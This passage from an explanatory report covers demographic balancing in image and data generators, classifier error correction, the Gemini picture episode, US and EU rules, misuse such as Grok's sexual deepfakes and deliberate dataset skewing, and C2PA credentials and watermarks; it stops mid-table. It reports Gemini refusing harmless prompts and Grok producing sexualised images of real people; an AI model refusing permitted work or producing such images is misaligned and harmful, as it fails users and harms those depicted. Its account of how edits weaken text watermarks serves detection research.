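A more basic limitation is that the occupational prompts named races or ethnic groups, while the test measured skin tone. Equal shares of four ethnic groups don't necessarily produce equal shares of three skin tones, so the low error partly depends on which groups GPT-4o listed. None of the three targets was the actual make-up of an occupation. The study therefore shows that a user can shift the output a long way in a chosen direction, but not that a request for "doctors as they are in the US" would produce an accurate mix. Nizam and Davis also didn't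 check whether naming a group changed the clothing or background.

### Counting groups in faces that belong to nobody

A generated face has no person behind it who could say which group they belong to. An attribute classifier records only how the face looks to a model trained on human labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore refer to perceived race, gender and age. Nizam and Davis decline to infer race from faces at all, arguing that racial categories vary with context and that appearance doesn't reliably reveal them.

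Even perceived categories need a correction, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose 80% of a generator's faces look male to human viewers and 20% look female, and the classifier is right about 90% of each. It labels as male 90% of the first group and, by mistake, 10% of the second:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The generator appears to be less skewed than it is. Write $p$ for the true share of male-looking faces, $r$ for the reported share, $t$ for the proportion of male-looking faces labelled male and $f$ for the proportion of female-looking faces labelled male. Then $r = tp + f(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

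$$p = \frac{r - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.80$$

With more than two groups, $t$ and $f$ become a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each group, and the correction inverts that table.

When the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, its mistakes pull the measured proportions toward 50:50. With 90% accuracy, a generator that drew only men would be measured at 90:10, while a balanced one would be measured correctly. Unequal accuracy is worse for a developer who uses the classifier to adjust the generator. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of male-looking faces and 85% of female-looking ones, a developer who adjusts the generator until the classifier reports 50:50 will get about 44% men and 56% women.

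The correction depends on accurate error rates. Rates measured on real photographs may not hold for generated ones, so the developer should have people label a sample of the generator's own images. A sample of 200 male-looking faces would estimate the 90% rate to within about four percentage points. If the true rate were 86%, the corrected share would be 84% instead of 80%, and if it were 94%, the corrected share would be 76%. Weak classifiers also magnify chance variation, because the formula divides by $t - f$. This makes random errors a quarter larger at 90% accuracy and five times as large at 60%.

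Treating the group named in the prompt as the truth, instead of using human labels, makes it impossible to separate the classifier's mistakes from the generator's. When GPT-5.5 labelled nearly half of Flux's "Hispanic/Latino" headshots as Asian, the error could have come from either model.

Most gender classifiers have only two outputs. If a user asks for 45% men, 45% women and 10% non-binary people, the classifier will label everyone in the last group as a man or a woman, and no correction can recover the sizes of three groups from the single share it reports. Adding a third output wouldn't fully solve the problem, because non-binary people have no common appearance. A generator could meet the target under such a classifier only by drawing whatever look its labellers associated with the word "non-binary".

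Skin tone avoids the question of identity, since it is visible in the picture. Software usually measures it with the individual typology angle, calculated from the skin's lightness $L^*$ and yellowness $b^*$:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

A face with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an individual typology angle of 45°. If dimmer lighting lowers the lightness to 60, the angle falls to 34°. This moves the same face from "light" to "medium", because a common boundary between Fitzpatrick types II and III is 41°.

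The Monk scale has ten tones instead of six and aims to cover a wider range of complexions. Nizam and Davis got consistent results with both scales. Still, a set of faces balanced on one scale is not balanced on the other, because the scales divide skin tones at different points. A set balanced by skin tone can also contain nobody who looks East Asian.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app is the leading case of rebalancing that users didn't want. In early February 2024 Google added a feature to the app that could draw people, using a model called Imagen 2. Users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also described outrage at an apparent refusal to draw white people. Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that Google stopped the app from generating people on 22 February. Raghavan, a senior vice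 president, published an explanation the next day.

Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. He wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that Google had never meant to refuse pictures of any group. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Pichai promised structural changes, better launch processes and more adversarial testing.

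According to Google, the mistake was less in the target than in which prompts it was applied to. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, but the date and the uniform nearly determine it. A system that only checks whether a racial term is missing will treat that prompt like a prompt for "a doctor". The refusals were a separate problem because they overrode the user's own choice, and a target of equal shares would not have required them.

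OpenAI had seen a milder form of the first fault four months earlier. Early versions of DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to nonhuman things. When a second model revised the prompts, the score on OpenAI's internal rewriting test rose from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without that step after weighing performance against delay and user experience.

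In his explanation, Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked or what shares it was meant to produce. Outsiders could see that the pictures of Vikings were wrong, but they had no stated target to check the pictures of doctors against.

### US rules for federal purchases

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 cites the episode without naming Google, saying that a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order directs federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. Truth-seeking means prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user asks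 for them or can readily see them.

That exception matters for rebalancing because a target that the user sets, as in Nizam and Davis's system, should be easier to defend than a hidden instruction to diversify every picture. The order seems to be aimed at such hidden instructions. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's), its specifications or its evaluations. The order gives no numerical standard, so it doesn't settle whether a federal health agency's pictures of doctors should match the population, the profession or neither.

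The order also defines a large language model as one that generates text, which leaves image generators to later guidance. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, provided that guidance in December 2025. Agencies must use it "where practicable" when deciding what documents to demand for tools that generate images or voices. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give staff a way to report violations. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

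Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have nevertheless been carrying it out. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon followed in October. It did so even though the memo only encourages its use for national security systems.

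The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a stricter rule on unbiased AI and then weakened it. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the GSA's June 2026 draft was tougher than its predecessor only in its duty of unbiased AI. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected to the wording. The final clause took effect on 19 October. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

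The government kept considerable power under the softer wording. It can run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes the output materially more biased. The clause doesn't specify how to measure bias, so correcting a model's original skew and restoring it could both look like reportable changes. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules and that formal rulemaking will follow. The executive order and the December memo still apply, so the two principles remain in force despite the GSA's change of wording.

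### Sensitive data under EU law

European law can also prevent a developer from holding the group labels that balancing requires. EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a hospital could use patients' sex without such an exception, but it would need one to use their ethnicity or medical records.

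The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools used in hiring or medicine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use the exception, but it does not require them to look for bias.

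The exception is narrow. Processing must be strictly necessary, a test that the EU's data protection authorities had urged legislators to keep, as the National Law Review reported. Six conditions apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
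- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition gives synthetic data priority over real sensitive data. It doesn't literally require a failed experiment with synthetic data, but the last condition requires a developer to be able to justify skipping that experiment. A test result would be the most convincing justification.

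For balancing, the preference can be circular. A hospital that wants to generate patients from an under-represented ethnic group normally has to train the generator on real patients whose ethnicity it knows, which is the processing the condition is meant to avoid. It can avoid this if someone else has already lawfully trained a suitable generator. Even then, it would need real patients with known ethnicity to check whether the balanced classifier treats them fairly. The experiments with synthetic test patients support this need, since in one of them the underdiagnosis rate estimated with the best generator was still off by nearly ten percentage points.

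The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out sending labelled patient records to an outside company's model for checking. The deletion rule conflicts with the advice to keep the original data to protect against feedback between generations of models. A hospital that deletes its ethnicity labels after correcting the bias may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

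An audit of an image generator's output mostly avoids these restrictions. A picture of a doctor who doesn't exist is nobody's personal data, so a developer can label its apparent ethnicity without relying on Article 4a. The restrictions still apply to pictures that copy a real person from the training data, and to the real, labelled faces needed to train the attribute classifier.

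## How can these models and their output be misused?

Balancing methods can add only to misuse of generators that depends on which group the output depicts. For example, a fraudster who pretends to belong to an immigrant community needs a face that could pass for a member's, and a company that wants to hide a gap in its data needs pictures of the people it left out. Other misuse does not depend on the group, as when a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate.

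### Sexual deepfakes

The best-documented misuse is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

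The journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classified 65% as sexualised. This share scales up to about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including pictures of men and children.

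AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of another 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, of whom 81% appeared to be women. So about 43% of the images appeared to show women in minimal clothing, which is close to the journalists' figure. The two sets of images hardly overlap, because the report covers 25 December to 1 January, according to its full version, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*.

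None of these figures is a direct count of non-consensual images. CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Its total could therefore include a man who asked for a picture of himself in swimming trunks. Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images and, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, made a "conservative" estimate of about one a minute in the images it observed on 31 December. That is far lower than the 190 sexualised images a minute that CCDH's total works out at.

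CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's category was probably broader than the legal one.

The estimates also miss a lot, including whatever people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Indicator mentions a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse imagery, that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The estimates also count images rather than victims. Figures for both are rare, but Conger and colleagues cite research that found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at the 2023 peak of MrDeepfakes, a forum that closed in 2025.

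AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries had banned Grok. X restricted Grok's account in January, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem continued. In October, the British media regulator, Ofcom, was still deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A European Commission investigation was also still open in December.

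Platforms' own reports are a poor guide to how common the abuse is. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. Outside researchers can also struggle to get data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that the company blocked his organisation's research into it.

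*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied 4chan, a forum where some users request fake nudes and others supply them, and found that the targets are shifting from celebrities to private individuals. Earlier research overlooked this shift because images of private individuals are scattered, circulate less widely and attract little public attention.

Most victims of this abuse are women, but it doesn't require control over group attributes, because the abuser supplies a photograph of the particular person they want to depict.

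### Invented people

A generator can also produce people who don't exist. A fraudster can give a fake account a face that nobody will recognise as stolen, and a few political operatives can pose as hundreds of worried locals. The demographic group does matter here, because someone posing as a member of a community needs a suitable face, name and way of writing. Some victims lose money, and others are misled into changing their political views. Real members of the community also suffer if outsiders start to doubt that they are genuine.

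Figures for this misuse are much weaker than those for sexual deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which users in the EU saw billions of times. The scammers' tactics included AI-generated content and fake accounts that posted adverts in bulk. But the AI content impersonated real public figures, and the totals include adverts made without AI. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can contest them.

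Political persuasion is even harder to measure, because anyone counting cases would need to know which accounts belong to people who don't exist, and the people running those accounts have good reason to hide this.

### Demeaning stereotypes

People also use generators to make degrading pictures of whole groups, and can produce them in quantity at almost no cost. These pictures can harm anyone in the group, including people who never see them but have to deal with others who did. AI Forensics found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images, and Indicator reported that Grok accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. These examples don't establish how often people make such pictures.

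Many stereotyped pictures come from users with no bad intentions. In Nizam and Davis's experiment, ordinary prompts gave people in low-status jobs darker skin than people in high-status jobs. Defaults like this probably produce far more stereotyped pictures than deliberate abuse does, because so many people type ordinary prompts. These defaults are also easier to study, because a researcher can send a neutral prompt a thousand times and count the results, while finding deliberate abuse means searching through what people post.

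### Skewing a dataset on purpose

The methods that balance a dataset can also unbalance it if someone sets a different target. Suppose a vendor wants a diagnostic classifier to flag fewer patients from group B, perhaps to save an insurer money. The vendor could take the hospital's 1,000 records and add 600 synthetic records to group B, all of healthy people. Each group would then have 800 records, so the vendor could truthfully describe the data as "50/50 by group". But the share of B's records that show the disease would fall from 20% to 5%. Even if the synthetic records were perfect, a classifier that can tell who belongs to B would estimate a 17% risk for a B patient whose true risk is 50%.

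The vendor could get a similar result by deleting most of B's sick patients, but that would make a small group even smaller, which a reviewer might notice. Adding records makes the group look better represented. A table of counts for all four combinations of group and label would make the problem obvious, because B would have 40 sick patients and 760 healthy ones.

Some image generators look up example pictures in a separate database while they work, so whoever controls the database can change the output without retraining the model. A developer can remove harmful pictures from the database, but someone else could fill it with only harmful ones.

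Deliberate skewing is hard to document because an honest mistake can produce the same data. OpenAI's filters accidentally skewed its training data against women, but a developer who wanted that result could have used the same filters and called it an accident.

### Synthetic faces as proof of diversity

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn about "diversity-washing", which means adding synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism of a dataset's make-up. They noticed the risk through work on an evaluation of face recognition software. Vendors often advertise accuracy of 97% or more, measured under ideal conditions, but police officers and judges can't easily check how well the software handles poor surveillance footage. The evaluation needed kinds of faces that existing collections lacked, so it used synthetic ones made with a commercial program from Synthesis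 AI.

The program was supposed to choose each face's race at random. Its first set of faces had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most were white. The program lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

Whitney and Norman's other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 synthetic people based on 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. If a tenth of the synthetic people were Black men, each scan of a Black man would be the basis for more than 300 faces on average. Software can vary the hair, clothing and expression, but someone has to decide which variations are realistic for each group, and Microsoft published few details about how it decided. Whitney and Norman describe the risk as statistical diversity without representational diversity.

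One argument is that software trained or tested on synthetic faces can keep failing on real people from the group those faces represent, while the balanced numbers make it look acceptable to buyers and regulators. The victims are the people it misidentifies, and face recognition errors have already led to unjust imprisonment.

Both examples show that a dataset can look more diverse than it is, but they don't show that anyone meant to mislead, or how often companies use synthetic faces to deflect criticism. Whitney and Norman also didn't measure whether systems built on these synthetic faces make more mistakes with real faces.

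Defenders of synthetic data can reply that a system should be judged by how it performs on real people. Moroianu and colleagues' classifier had smaller underdiagnosis gaps on real X-rays after training on synthetic ones, whether because of balance or because of more data. A generator can also contain more information about a group than the dataset it supplements, as Stable Diffusion did about blond men in Basu and colleagues' experiments.

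These replies are convincing when a developer trains on synthetic data and tests on real people. They don't help a company whose only evidence of fairness is a test on synthetic faces, because tests on synthetic data can give very inaccurate results, as Ibrahim and colleagues' did for underdiagnosis.

Whitney and Norman accept some uses of synthetic test data. They defend its use in the face recognition evaluation because the aim was to keep unfounded claims about the technology out of criminal justice. A synthetic test can expose a weakness, which someone can then confirm on real faces, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the software is fair.

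### Avoiding consent

Whitney and Norman also worry that synthetic data lets companies avoid asking people for permission to use their data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive people about how they collect or use data. In several settlements, it made companies delete both the data and the models trained on it, and losing a model can cost a company far more than a fine. These include settlements with the photo app Everalbum and with WeightWatchers over its Kurbo app.

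Synthetic data can make this penalty harder to apply. If a company trains a model only on synthetic faces, the FTC may struggle to identify anyone whose consent the company needed. If those faces came from a generator trained on improperly collected photographs, investigators have to trace the model back through several datasets, and the company may not have kept records of them.

Whitney and Norman give the example of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system wrongly identified people in certain protected groups as more likely to commit crimes. The system had trained on footage of customers who hadn't consented. If it had trained on synthetic faces instead, the FTC could have argued only that Rite Aid used the system unfairly, not that it collected the data deceptively. The FTC won a settlement on grounds of unfairness, but the case was the first of its kind and unusually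 egregious.

Synthetic data is usually derived from data about real people. Programs that build faces from parts often start with scans of real heads, and generators learn from photographs. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that the same evaluation used a collection of celebrity photographs gathered without the subjects' informed consent.

Getting those people's consent may not be enough either, because data from a few volunteers can reveal a lot about everyone who resembles them. If 30 Black men agree to a scan, software trained on those scans may get better at recognising millions of other Black men who did not consent.

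Supporters of synthetic data have several possible answers:

- Collecting real faces can violate consent too. IBM faced a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law because it had used people's public photographs without written permission in a dataset called Diversity in Faces.
- Gathering more data on disadvantaged groups can expose them to more surveillance, as Whitney and Norman themselves point out.
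- EU law now requires organisations to consider synthetic data before they use real sensitive data to correct bias.
- A company doesn't avoid consent if everyone whose data trained the generator agreed to that use.

Whitney and Norman accept the last point. They also suggest that communities could produce synthetic data about themselves, so that members decide how the data depicts them.

Good records would resolve much of the dispute. If a company can show which photographs trained its generator and on what terms it obtained them, the FTC can still find deception and order the company to delete the models. Records wouldn't settle whether a community wants face recognition to work better on its members. There is little evidence on how often companies use synthetic data to avoid consent, and the synthetic version of the Rite Aid case is hypothetical.

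### Do fairness methods make misuse easier?

Some researchers who develop better control over attributes warn that their methods could help people make deepfakes. Cong and colleagues, whose model can generate rare combinations such as a man with earrings, say that it makes deepfakes "more flexible" but also helps to remove bias. The warning matters only if the new method lets an abuser do something that an ordinary prompt doesn't.

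The new method does almost nothing to help people make sexual deepfakes. The extra training prompts for Cong and colleagues' face model each combined a sex with two to six of 33 traits, such as a goatee or a pointy nose. None of the prompts named anyone, whereas a deepfake has to look like a particular person. The method also improved control over the generated faces only slightly. Software that had to pick each face's caption from 100 candidates was right 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for faces from the best earlier model.

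Someone who needs one invented face gains little more. If a group makes up 1% of a model's normal output, getting one picture of it takes about 100 attempts on average. That takes about five minutes at the speed Kim, Kim and Baik measured for an unmodified model. Naming the group in the prompt is usually much faster. Even for Flux's "Hispanic/Latino" headshots, which often missed their target, a few attempts would normally be enough.

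Ordinary prompts are enough to produce many varied fake people, without any fairness research. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write training data for topic classifiers. When they asked for news articles without specifying a place, a classifier assigned 68% of them to North America and under 1% to Africa. They then had software choose a subtopic, location, style and length at random for each prompt. The articles became more varied, and classifiers trained on this kind of data matched those trained on data from the simpler prompts, at 5% of the querying cost. The same approach would work for invented people, although Yu and colleagues varied places and writing styles rather than people's identities.

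The picture changes when the misuse involves a whole dataset:

| Misuse | What the abuser needs | What balancing adds to ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | A real person's likeness | Almost nothing |
| Invented people | Believable members of a group | Fewer attempts when the model draws the group badly |
| Demeaning stereotypes | A model that accepts the request | Almost nothing |
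| Deliberate skewing | Many records with a chosen group and label | Precise control over each group-label cell |
| Diversity-washing | Many examples of the missing group | A cheap way to fill the gap |
| Avoiding consent | A substitute for real people's data | Substitutes for the people who are hardest to recruit |

Fairness methods therefore make misuse easier, mainly for organisations that build datasets and classifiers. They hardly help an anonymous user who wants to humiliate someone. Access controls are of limited use against this kind of misuse, because a dishonest dataset builder would give the same reason for requesting access as an honest one.

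The risk of misuse also depends on the type of generator. Anyone can use a public image model to depict people in almost any situation. A hospital might have a generator that produces only chest X-rays and that only approved researchers can use. An X-ray has no recognisable face, so it is useless for a sexual deepfake or a fake social media account. Someone with access could still invent patients for a fraudulent study or support a false insurance claim with a fake scan. Control over the patients' sensitive attributes would help with the fraudulent study, which needs a believable mix of patients. These risks are inferred from what the model can produce, not from known cases.

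The medical generator poses a greater threat to patients' privacy. Dombrowski and Kainz showed with marked X-rays that requests for unusual cases can retrieve copies of training patients' images. Requests for a small group might do the same. Restricting access to the generator wouldn't protect those patients if the hospital published the balanced dataset.

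## How can synthetic content be traced to its source?

Someone who finds a picture online can look for its origin in the data attached to the file or in the picture itself. A signed record in the attached data can identify the program that made the picture and the date, but it is easy to lose. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical signal in the pixels, is harder to lose but usually identifies only the company whose model made the picture. The generator's operator has to add both, so someone who runs their own copy of a model can often leave them out.

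### Content credentials

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology companies set up. It calls these records content credentials. An explainer by C2PA describes how they work. For a generated picture, the steps are:

1. The generator's software writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. They include the name of the tool, the time, and a code for content that a trained model created.
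2. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the picture at all.
3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a document called a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the signed package in the image file or stores it elsewhere.
5. When someone opens the picture, their software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the claim. It also checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted issuers.
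6. If everything matches, the software displays a badge or icon.

An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier ones, so the file carries a history of its edits. Other programs don't record their edits. If someone crops the picture in one of them, the old hash no longer matches. If they then open it in a program that does support the standard, whoever signs the new record also vouches for the crop, even though the history doesn't mention it.

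A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. The record's statements may still be false, and the picture may still be misleading. For example, a camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a deepfake on a screen.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes a minimum record for AI content of the time, the tool and the type of source. Developers can add the model's name, the degree of human oversight, the random seed, the guidance strength and a link to the training data. They can also mark the part that AI changed, such as one speaker's face between two points in a video.

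The prompt is the most useful optional entry in a credential for balanced output. If a service adds "woman" to a request for "an engineer" without telling the user, a credential that includes the final prompt would reveal the change. But the service can leave the prompt out, and may have good reason to, because prompts can contain personal information.

Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can strip out the credential. The viewer then loses the information it held about the tool, date and editing history, along with the signature, and can't tell the picture from one that never had a credential. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository. Software can find that copy through a watermark in the picture or by searching with a fingerprint, a summary of the picture's features that stays similar after small changes.

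C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, notes that fingerprints are not statistically unique, so a match links a picture to a record less firmly than a hash does. Recovering a credential also fails if nobody stored a copy or the viewer's software doesn't look for one. Viewers can infer little about a picture from a missing credential, because adding one is optional and many genuine photographs have none.

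### Watermarks in images

A simple image watermark makes half the pixels slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. The detector adds up the brightness of the first half and subtracts the brightness of the second. The difference is close to zero in an ordinary picture and larger in a watermarked one.

Suppose a picture has a million pixels, whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the watermark moves each pixel by one step, it adds 1,000,000 to the difference. Chance would typically produce a difference of about $50 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 50{,}000$. The signal is therefore 20 times as large as the noise, even though a change of one step is invisible.

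Cropping or resizing the picture would misalign this simple pattern, so practical systems use neural networks trained to place and read marks that survive such changes. According to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026), Google and OpenAI both watermark their models' images with SynthID, a Google technology.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, a random number might determine whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now derives this random choice from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can test whether a text's word choices are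 consistent with that key.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text with some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in how they rated answers with and without the watermark.

The statistics are easiest to see in a simplified scheme. At each position, the key divides the vocabulary into a marked half and an unmarked half, with a different division each time. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will choose marked tokens about half the time. A watermarked model chooses them more often. If $m$ of a text's $n$ tokens are marked, the test score is

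$$z = \frac{m - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. For 130 marked tokens out of 200,

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 4.2$$

Only about one human text in 75,000 would reach 130 by chance.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 tokens are marked, the share is still 65%, but $z$ is only 1.9, and about one human text in 25 would score that high. Factual passages and computer code are also hard to watermark because they leave the model few choices. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

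Editing weakens the signal too. Each division depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word also disrupts the test for the next few. If ten scattered replacements disrupt 50 of the 200 tokens, about half of those 50 will still count as marked by chance. The expected total then falls from 130 to about 122, and $z$ falls to about 3.2. A complete rewrite would reduce the expected $z$ to zero.

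Tests generally find that image and text watermarks survive everyday changes, such as compression and light editing, better than deliberate attempts to remove them. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission knows of no single marking technique that meets the EU's legal standard, so companies need to combine several.

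### A million human texts

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people when a detector checks a large number of texts. Suppose someone checks a million human texts and 10,000 watermarked ones, each 200 tokens long, and that 65% of the tokens in watermarked texts are marked on average. The result depends on where they set the threshold:

| Marked tokens needed | Human texts flagged | Watermarked texts found | Human share of all flagged texts |
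|---|---|---|---|
| 117 of 200 | About 10,000 | About 9,800 | About half |
| 130 of 200 | About 13 | About 5,300 | About 0.2% |

The lower threshold wrongly flags only 1% of human-written texts, yet about half of the texts it flags are human-written. The higher threshold almost eliminates these errors but misses nearly half of the watermarked texts. The choice is easier with longer texts because the scores of human and watermarked writing differ more.

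Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't identify text from another company's model. A school that wanted to cover 20 companies would have to run 20 tests, which would raise the number of false alarms at the higher threshold from about 13 to about 260.

Anthropic also cautions that a real match makes it likely that Claude was involved at some point, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. The lack of a match doesn't show that a person wrote the text, either. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models may not mark their text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words.

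### Records for balanced datasets

A mark on each image can show that the image is synthetic, but not why the developer added it or what mix of groups the whole set should have. A balanced dataset therefore needs its own record. For the hospital that added 600 synthetic records to its 1,000 real ones, the record could contain:

| Entry | The hospital's dataset | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
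| A synthetic flag on each item | 600 flagged records, all in group B | Different disease rates in the real and synthetic records |
| The generator and its version | The model's name, version and settings | A fault in one version of the generator |
| The source data | Hashes of the original records and the names of any outside datasets | Test patients whose data also trained the generator |
| The target distribution | 400 records in each group-label cell | A claim of "50/50 by group" that hides unequal disease rates |
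| The attribute classifier | None if the hospital uses recorded sex, otherwise the model and its error rates | Group shares that are wrong because the classifier is better at recognising one group |

The flag also lets later developers limit the feedback that occurs when models train on unlabelled synthetic data. The record should include how many generated items the developer discarded and why, because filtering can remove unusual cases.

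C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to sign a dataset. If the dataset is one file, a single hash is enough. For a large collection, the developer lists the location and hash of every file, and can sign the training, test and evaluation parts separately. If a file format can't hold a credential, the developer stores the credential in a separate file alongside the data.

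This C2PA guidance is mainly meant to detect tampering, such as an attacker changing the labels to corrupt a model. It has a code for synthetic data and ways to record the model and its training data. It has no specific field for the target distribution or the attribute classifier, but developers could add both because C2PA lets them define their own assertions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed draft templates for broader documentation that would describe datasets and models to the public, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a later version of the draft to a standards body, which could develop it into a voluntary standard. A developer who needs a record now could combine a signed C2PA manifest with their own fields for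 the group targets.

A signed dataset can still contain a false record. The vendor who added 600 healthy patients to group B could flag them all as real and sign the result, and every hash would match. But the signature would be evidence that the vendor made that specific false statement.

Watermarks in training images can undo the balancing. If every synthetic X-ray belongs to group B and contains a hidden pattern, the classifier can use the pattern to separate real images from synthetic ones, as it can with visible traces of editing. A flag in a separate file avoids this risk because the file is not part of the classifier's input.

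### What the law requires

The EU and California both introduced marking rules in August 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act treats the company that offers a generative system (the provider) differently from an organisation or professional that uses it (the deployer).

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
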